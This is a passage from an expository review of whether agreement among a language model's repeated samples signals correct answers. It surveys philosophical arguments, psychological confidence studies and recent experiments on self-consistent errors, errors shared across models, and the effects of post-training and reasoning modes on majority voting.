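A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for this. It still assumes that judgments are independent once the common causes are fixed, but it requires only that competence be at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall below it by that amount. Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit that is normally below 1. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

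To apply this theorem, suppose the 1,000 questions all call for a yes or a no. The model is right 95% of the time on 700 of them, 50% of the time on 200 and 5% of the time on 100. A single answer is then right 77% of the time. As the tester takes more samples, the accuracy of majority voting approaches but never exceeds 80%, which is the first 70% of the questions plus half of the next 20%.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

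Philosophers have debated the more general question of whether coherence among beliefs or reports makes them more likely to be true. Laurence BonJour argued that it does in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He started from C. I. Lewis's example of several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently give the same account of an event. Lewis thought their agreement could make the account highly probable even though each report alone counted for little. BonJour argued further that the individual reports need no initial credibility, because their truth could still be the best explanation of why they agree.

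BonJour applied this to a person's whole system of beliefs. A novel can be coherent without being true, so he also required the system to keep taking in new observations, which are beliefs that arise without deliberate inference. He argued that if the system remains coherent over a long period despite this input, the best explanation is that it corresponds to the world.

A calculation of the kind that BonJour's critics used shows what the witnesses need. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a robbery, and each witness independently names the right person with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If *k* witnesses name the same suspect, the chance that he is guilty is

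*r*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*r*<sup>*k*</sup> + 9 × ((1 − *r*)/9)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Suppose each witness is right only 20% of the time. If two of them name the same suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 36%. If five do, it is 86%. So Lewis was right that poor witnesses can together provide strong evidence. But if each witness is right 10% of the time, which is no better than picking a name at random, the formula gives 10% however many witnesses agree, so agreement among reports with no initial credibility adds no evidence.

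Independence is just as important. If four of the five witnesses only repeat what they heard from the fifth, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single report, and the probability stays at 20%.

A defender of BonJour can reply that we seldom know in advance how reliable a witness is, and that agreement is a reason to think the witnesses reliable. Both points are sound, but if there is a real possibility that a witness is reliable, the witness is more likely than chance to be right even before we consider agreement, unless we suspect equally strongly that the witness is lying. So the reply usually relies on the initial credibility that BonJour hoped to do without. He later gave up the coherence theory.

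A more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared sets of reports whose contents were equally probable at the outset. In some pairs, one set was more likely to be true if the witnesses were fairly unreliable, and the other if they were more reliable. No measure of coherence that ignores reliability can rank such a pair correctly in both cases. Erik Olsson similarly proved in *Against Coherence* (2005) that no informative measure of coherence guarantees that more coherence means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal.

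These results matter most for sets of different claims that fit together, such as the sentences of a biography. When ten samples all give the same date, they are clearly coherent, and their value as evidence depends on credibility and independence. A model usually has some initial credibility because it learned from text that is often true. But its ten samples come from one source, like copies of the same newspaper, so they don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

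### How people judge their own answers

People also seem to treat consistency as a sign of truth. In 1975, the psychologist Asher Koriat asked participants to match pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages with their English equivalents. For example, did *tuun* and *luk* mean "deep" and "shallow" or the reverse? Participants did slightly better than chance, which might reflect a natural association between sounds and meanings. But they were right 66% of the time when they felt most confident and 54% of the time when they thought they were guessing wildly, and it was hard to see how people who had never heard a language could tell when they were right.

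Koriat suspected that participants' confidence followed whatever made an answer popular, rather than whether it was right. The first study couldn't separate the two, because most participants chose the right answer to most items. In a second study, he added many items on which people tended to choose the wrong meaning. On these items, participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

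In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-option questions, rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, and answered all the questions again after a short break. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions. A clear majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13, while the other 57 had no clear majority.

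The correlation between a student's confidence and accuracy averaged +0.47 on questions where the majority was right and −0.24 on the 13 where it was wrong, so greater confidence went with more errors on those 13. The students answered them correctly 23% of the time but gave an average confidence of 69%.

The second round of answers followed the same pattern, with students repeating right answers more often than wrong ones when the majority was right, and wrong answers more often when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 72.5% in answers they later repeated and 56.4% in answers they later changed. Some students may have remembered their first answers, which would have increased the repetition. Separate samples from a model do not have this problem, because the model has no access to its earlier answers.

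*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that people answer questions by a process much like repeated sampling. A person facing a two-choice question brings to mind a handful of considerations, chooses the answer most of them favour, and feels more confident the more they agree. If 70% of the available considerations favour one answer and the person draws seven, that answer will win 87% of the time. People with similar experiences draw on much the same considerations, so the answer one person gives consistently also tends to be the popular one.

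In the experiment most similar to sampling a model, three women answered the same 84 word-matching questions 20 times, on successive days where possible. Each was more confident on average when she gave her usual answer, but only by two to six percentage points. In other experiments, participants judged five times which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On items they usually got wrong, participants were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Koriat concluded that confidence reflects how reliably a person would make the same choice again, though people mean it as a judgment of whether the choice is correct.

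*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments on general knowledge, perception, memory and predictions of other people's choices, including five from other research groups. All 16 showed the same reversal. In two of the memory experiments, participants were right slightly more than half the time on the items meant to mislead them, so these two are a less direct test of what happens when most people are wrong.

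According to Koriat, people use coherence as a substitute for correspondence with the facts, which usually works because they have learned more truths than falsehoods from experience. When he chose pairs of European countries at random and asked which had the larger population, participants were right about 80% of the time. Consistency is a good guide to truth on questions like these, but a poor one when a researcher selects misleading questions, even if the same people answer them.

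The choice of questions should affect tests of language models in the same way. SimpleQA, which leaves out questions that models found easy, probably has a higher proportion of misleading questions than ordinary use does. A threshold set on one collection of questions may therefore accept too many wrong answers, or reject too many right ones, on another.

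## How often answers that agree are wrong

The example of 1,000 questions assumed that the model gave the same wrong answer every time to one question in ten. In experiments, this proportion varies widely with the model and the questions. The experiments measure two rates that are easy to confuse: the share of a model's wrong answers that it gives in every sample, and the share of its unanimous answers that are wrong.

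Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. When resampled, it repeats 10 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones every time. Resampling therefore cannot reveal half of its errors. But only 10 of its 80 unanimous answers, or one in eight, are wrong.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that resampling misses. For each question, they took the model's default answer, generated at temperature zero, and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They used mutual entailment to check whether all 16 answers meant the same. They classed a wrong default answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 matched, and as an inconsistent error if even one sample differed.

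They applied this definition to nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Resampling therefore catches a smaller share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 300 errors and a larger one makes 180, and each total includes 100 self-consistent errors, the share that resampling cannot catch rises from a third to more than half.

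The counts depend on the sampling settings. An answer with a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1.0 has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples. If the answer is a single token with only one alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises its probability to about 0.997 and its chance of appearing in all 15 samples to 96%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

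They also tested how well four kinds of confidence score detect each type of error. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors in each. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Confidence score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
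| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy performs much worse on these errors almost by definition, because it measures how much answers vary, and Tan and colleagues selected wrong answers that did not vary. If every wrong answer had zero entropy and one right answer in ten had more than zero, the AUROC would be 0.45, close to the result in the table. Token probabilities have a similar problem, because an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability.

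A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict whether its answer is right. It needs labelled examples for training, but it does not depend on variation between samples. It still detected self-consistent errors less well than inconsistent ones in all eight combinations of model and dataset. A probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ did worse, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 8B. So the model's hidden states contain some information about these errors, but a tester needs labelled answers, preferably on similar questions, to use it.

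A pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) was smaller and used a stricter standard of agreement. It drew ten answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to each question from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. About 12% of the model's wrong answers were identical in all ten samples. Other wrong answers may have agreed in meaning but differed in wording.

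Li and colleagues then trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, to encourage varied replies. Afterwards, the models' wrong answers became less consistent in meaning, while their right answers changed much less. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84, though fine-tuning without the extra wordings also raised it, to 0.80. Some repeated errors are therefore not firmly fixed, but only someone who can retrain the model can use this method.

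### When every wrong answer falls in one group

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY studied wrong answers from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, including financial questions, handwritten cheques and long regulatory documents. They usually drew ten samples at temperature 1.0, and reported how often all the samples for a wrongly answered question fell into a single meaning group, which makes the ordinary semantic entropy zero.

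The share ranged from 39% to 99%. It was lowest on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions such as how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The number depends on the jurisdiction, so the samples can vary for good reason. The share was highest on summaries of invented financial texts, which the researchers filled with similar names and nearby figures to encourage mistakes.

The 99% figure does not mean that the models made the same mistake in every summary. Pawar and colleagues used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, rather than grouping them by entailment. Two long summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same group, even if only one is right.

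The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this happened. On the financial summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A measure that scored how similar the answers were, without sorting them into groups, reached 0.75. The summaries must therefore have differed in ways related to their errors. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same measure reached only 0.47, so the finer comparison does not always help.

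Token probabilities can also recover information that the grouping loses. If a model writes 2021 when the right answer is 2022, a program that compares whole answers will treat the two dates as almost the same, but the model may have assigned a substantial probability to the correct final digit. To detect such uncertainty, Pawar and colleagues combined the average uncertainty at each token with the variation in the model's overall confidence from one sample to the next.

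Among questions with a single meaning group, the median of this uncertainty score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on all seven datasets except SQuAD. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers scored below the median right answer, and an uninformative score would put about half of them below it. Token probabilities therefore helped identify wrong answers on some datasets but not on others.

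No method was best in every comparison. Classifiers that used both semantic and token information were best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but they needed labelled answers for training. Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

### When unanimous answers are wrong

Agreement can still be useful when a model repeats a high share of its errors, since it may repeat far more right answers than wrong ones. Ding used the graduate students' samples to measure how often answers with high agreement are wrong. Each entry in the data is one student's run of one question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed in 77% of entries. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries (95% interval, 40% to 56%).

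GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all its GPQA entries. Counting only the entries that met the agreement threshold of 0.8 lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. By subtraction, the error rate for the remaining entries was about 65%. Agreement carried some information, but the model's answers agreed so often that the threshold did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

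On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 but less consistent, with an average agreement share of 0.82 compared with 0.89. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.20 for GPT-4.1. The highest correlations, up to 0.59, came from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses rarely match. GPT-4.1's correlation on AIME was only 0.31.

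Many of the errors recurred across students, though the students wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 found high agreement on a wrong answer and at most 30% of samples correct. A few of these cases may come from faulty test questions, since Ding found some that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

When a model gives the same letter 50 times, this may also partly reflect a preference for a position in the list of options. Ding reran 48 questions with the options in two random orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in the original order and both new ones for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its text, when an even spread would have been 25%.

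The data have several weaknesses. Students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. To check whether this mattered, Ding reran the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini, with average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82, but both answered 48% of the questions correctly. The rerun was too small to confirm the difference in rank correlation.

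The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and lack the training in extended reasoning that many later models have had. Ding also tested three newer Anthropic models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each and no control over temperature. Among answers with agreement of at least 0.8, the error rate was 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was the most consistent of the three but less accurate than Sonnet. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they don't support the idea that the most consistent model is the most trustworthy.

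The 48% error rate comes from one model on a very difficult test, so it should not be treated as the general error rate for answers that agree. In the SimpleQA experiment, o1-preview's agreement matched its accuracy much more closely. Ding therefore concludes that agreement is useful only within a "regime", a set of conditions that includes the model, the range of possible answers and the purpose. Agreement works better when it is not close to its maximum, and it can save money even where it gives a poor estimate of accuracy. In a simulation on the students' data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate.

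Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. When Ding simulated a system that sent low-agreement questions to a larger model, the system's best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% from using GPT-4.1-mini for every question.

### Agreement between different models

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's won't catch an error that both make, and two models may have learned the same mistake even if different companies trained them. On the GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched in 6 of 12 cases, which could be a coincidence.

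Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the same question on a much larger scale, using answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and mostly ten options per question. The average there was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

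Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these similarities. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of the overlap among accurate models, because those that correctly answer a mislabelled question are all marked wrong for giving the same answer.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across models because two accurate models will agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would predict:

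*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed probability that two models choose the same option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the probability for two independent models that are just as accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A *κ* of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they agree 75% of the time, *κ* is about 0.28.

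Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. *κ* tended to be higher among more accurate models. Difficult questions were not the main cause of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

The measure assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Two models that can't identify the capital of Australia could both choose Sydney even if they have nothing else in common.

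Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected five answers per question from 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they accounted for tempting wrong options by using the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. The pairs still shared more errors than predicted. Some of the excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model, because the calculation assumes that the two models err independently.

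They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten the other's, after removing the effect of which characters each used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess of shared errors fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the most different fifth. Choosing a second model that writes differently may therefore reduce shared errors, but the most different pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance. This is a correlation, so it does not show that making a model's writing more distinctive would make its errors more independent.

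These shared errors limit the accuracy of voting across models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one without an answer key.

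Errors also coincide on open-ended questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns Fermi estimation, which means making a rough estimate of a quantity. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, while the correlation for two different models was 0.59. The average of *n* estimates whose errors have pairwise correlation *r* is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Thirty answers from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

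For a fixed question and prompt, the correlation between one model's answers was close to zero. The samples were therefore independent in the narrow sense discussed with Condorcet's theorem, but they varied around a wrong estimate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation reflects events that nobody could have predicted, rather than shared misconceptions. For example, two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors, because both miss by the same amount in the same direction each time.

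### Why few repeated errors recur in another model

Tan and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, and Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They concluded that self-consistent errors are often specific to one model.

The figures of 9.6% and 60% measure different things. Kim and colleagues considered only cases in which both models were wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included cases in which the second model was right. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. Suppose the Llama model is wrong on 40% of the questions, gives the same wrong answer as Qwen on half of those, and repeats it in every sample for half of these matches. The overlap is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, even though the models give the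 same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong.

How often wrong answers match by chance also depends on the question format. If two models each choose a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they will match a third of the time. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which have many possible wrong answers, so random errors would seldom match. An overlap of 9.6% could therefore be far above chance, but they did not report a chance level. Their figure also comes from a single pair of models, and the second was much larger than the first.

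A second model is useful if it repeats few of the first model's wrong answers. In the example of 1,000 questions, five samples per question gave about 542 unanimous right answers and 77 unanimous wrong ones, so 87.5% were right. Suppose a second model gives the same answer for 80% of the right ones. If it also repeats 10% of the wrong ones, about 98% of the answers on which the two models agree will be right. If it repeats half of the wrong ones, about 92% will be. The benefit depends on how many errors the particular pair of models shares, and a tester needs an answer key to measure that.

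Tan and colleagues also fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. They then tried four second models on the errors of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All four helped, including two with only 3 billion parameters. The largest gain came from Llama 3.1 70B, which is larger than the Qwen model and from a different family.

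## Why a model repeats the same wrong answer

A model repeats a wrong answer in every sample when it gives that answer nearly all of the probability. Researchers have proposed five main causes: a misconception that is common in the training text, a shortcut that every sample follows, a preference for one position in a list of options, training that concentrates probability on one answer, and step-by-step reasoning. The evidence that misconceptions cause repeated errors is mostly indirect. Experiments support the other four causes more directly, though often in small models or artificial settings. None of the experiments measures how much each cause contributes to a model's errors in ordinary use.

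### Falsehoods, shortcuts and option positions

A model trained to predict text learns what people often write, whether or not it is true. If most pages that mention a legend present it as history, the model will probably do the same in every sample. Models trained on much the same web pages should then share many of their repeated errors, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the repeated errors of a Llama model and a Qwen model. But Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors on financial questions 3.5 times as often as they would have if they had erred independently. Common misconceptions could explain this, but so could questions that confuse any model.

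An explanation based on misconceptions also has to fit findings about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the agreement share was well calibrated for nearly all the base models tested when they answered without reasoning first. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer.

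Even a calibrated model repeats some wrong answers. Among questions to which it gives the same answer 95% of the time, that answer will be wrong for about one in twenty, and a common misconception may well be the reason. But Ding found a 48% error rate among GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA Diamond. Misconceptions alone would not easily produce a rate that high unless the questions were unusually misleading, which they may be, since GPQA's wrong options were designed to be plausible.

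*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested the effect of shortcuts by planting them in training data, where certain family names usually went with particular personal attributes. For example, if most people named Moreau in the data lived in Lyon, a model might answer "Lyon" every time it was asked where an unfamiliar Moreau lived. The planted correlations led to confident errors that detection methods missed. Training the models to decline questions they couldn't answer did not help when the correlations were strong.

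The researchers also prove that, for a simplified type of learning system, any system that generalizes well will inevitably rely on such correlations. A system that only memorizes its examples makes these errors easy to detect, but it generalizes poorly. Because the researchers created the correlations themselves, the experiment is good evidence that shortcuts can cause confident errors. It is still unknown how many of an ordinary model's repeated errors come from shortcuts in natural text.

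The best established cause of repeated wrong answers on multiple-choice questions is a preference for options in a particular position. Ding reshuffled the options and found that some of the agreement depends on their order. This preference can't explain the errors that models repeat on open-ended questions, which have no options.

### Training that concentrates probability on one answer

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions, please users or solve problems correctly. Much of this post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

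Reinforcement learning can push a model to stop varying its answers. Suppose a base model gives answer A to a certain kind of question 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that these figures match how often each is right. If every right answer earns one point, the model averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question. It would average 0.60 by always answering A, so training pushes it to do that. Its accuracy then rises by eight percentage points, but it is wrong in every sample on the 40% of questions where B is right.

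*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports overconfidence of this kind in post-trained models. Its experiments include three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one without post-training and two with different kinds of post-training. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo-7B, whose agreement share predicted correctness less well after each stage of post-training. Post-training is therefore a well-supported cause of excessive agreement, though its effect varies with the method.

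Some of the effect may be easy to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. If one answer is 32 times as likely as the only alternative at temperature 1, it is four times as likely at 2.5, so its probability falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The chance that ten samples all give that answer falls from about 74% to 11%. A higher temperature can expose the model's uncertainty, but it can't correct the error. The researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause damage that changing the temperature would not fix.

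Developers can also design the training reward to discourage repeated errors. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other sampled answers and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. The method has the same aim as the varied training examples Li and colleagues used, but it requires someone to know which answers are right.

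### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They also differ from other models in their training data, size and post-training, so comparing two models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that lets the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the learned parameters.

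Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models for comparison. The 1,171 problems came from three sets of open-ended mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). With eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6, this gave 74,944 answers, half of them from Qwen3.

To measure how concentrated the errors were, Althoubi used the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the samples for the same problem are identical. If there are *n* wrong answers to a problem and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give the particular answer *a*, the index is

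*C* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *n<sub>a</sub>*(*n<sub>a</sub>* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose two of eight samples are right, and the other six are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. With six wrong answers, four of them the same, *C* = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. *C* would be 1 if all six were 12 and 0 if all six were different. Right answers don't enter the formula, so a model can't get a higher score just by being more accurate.

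The average index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all point this way about one time in a thousand. These ten are not fully independent, because they use the same problems and only two sizes of one model family. In four of them, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The evidence for the effect is that it appears at both sizes and on every benchmark.

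The averages could also mislead because reasoning changes which problems the model gets wrong. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off, but to only 25 with it on. Those 25 may be the problems with the most tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median rise of 0.12.

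The 8B model also produced fewer distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on (339) than with it off (522). This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors will normally produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

A preference for option positions can't explain the whole pattern, since the index also rose on mathematics problems with no options. Althoubi argues that this preference can't explain the rise on multiple-choice tests either, because the parameters and the prompt stayed the same.

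The experiment is strong evidence that Qwen3's reasoning mode concentrates its errors on fewer different answers, but it does not show that reasoning always has this effect. Qwen3 still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem with the mode off, and about 6,300 with it on, so the experiment compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The developers also trained the model to work in both modes, which may have affected how varied its answers are in each.

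Results from base models support this caution. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, meaning their common answers were right more often than those answers' share of the samples suggested. Long reasoning may therefore make a model repeat the same wrong answer mainly when post-training rewarded such reasoning, but no experiment described here has separated the effects of reasoning and post-training.

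An early mistake may determine much of the rest of an answer. Chakrabarti found that in long factual answers, a false claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false, with larger ratios in larger models. Semantic entropy was also about 30% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim. This explains how a model can become confident partway through an answer, but not why separate samples, which each start afresh, so often make the same first mistake.

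### What concentrated errors do to majority voting

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and the most common answer wins the vote. If three answers are right and the five wrong ones split into groups of two, two and one, the right answer wins, but if four of the wrong ones are the same, it loses. Repeating the same wrong answer should therefore make voting less useful, but only on problems where right answers are in the minority.

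Reasoning also makes such problems rarer. Althoubi calls problems where fewer than half of the samples are right the "danger zone". This includes problems where no sample is right, which voting can't fix. Averaged over the ten comparisons, 37% of problems were in this zone with reasoning off and 14% with it on. The reduction was much larger on AIME (from 80% to 17% for the 8B model) than on GPQA Diamond (from 47% to 34%).

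The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, though, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When only a minority of samples were right, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. One would expect such a difference if concentrated errors make voting less useful, but it could be due to chance.

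Agreement was still a useful confidence score with reasoning on. For the 8B model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other four benchmarks combined, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 with reasoning off.

Majority voting works less well on a test that is very hard for the model. Bahuguna had two older models without special training in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Compared with a single answer, a majority vote over the 64 lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

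Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose that on six out of ten questions, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins every vote, so accuracy on these questions falls to zero. On the other four questions, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and voting raises accuracy to nearly 100%. Average accuracy rises from 36% to 40% because each gain is twice as large as each loss.

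Bahuguna's percentages are therefore less surprising than they first appear. If a vote is right on 37% of the questions, a wrong answer wins on the other 63%, and voting lowers accuracy on nearly all of those where some samples were right. Any model whose votes are right less than half the time is likely to show a similar pattern. The result matters most to a user with one hard question, because voting may lower accuracy on that question even though it raises the average.

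Bahuguna tried to identify the questions on which voting would help. One method was to draw eight samples and accept their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise to vote over 64 samples. With Qwen, this method was 36.8% accurate, practically the same as always voting, and used 37% fewer samples. When at least 75% of all the samples for a question agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time with Qwen and only 28.6% with Llama.

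Bahuguna does not explain why agreement fails. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning concentrates errors, but neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model, so that can't be the only cause.

Another possible remedy is to give more weight to answers in which the model seems more confident, judging by signals such as token probabilities and output length. Althoubi tested seven such weightings on eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode separately) and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correcting for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, compared with 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

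Further measurements by Bahuguna suggest why token probabilities help so little. In a new set of samples from Qwen2.5-7B, the option letter the model chose was typically at least 780 million times as likely as the next most likely letter, even in samples where its answer differed from the most common one. The reasoning before the letter has apparently settled the choice by the time the model writes it. The uncertainty would then lie in which chain of reasoning the model writes, but Bahuguna inferred this and did not observe it directly.

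### Training a model to agree with itself

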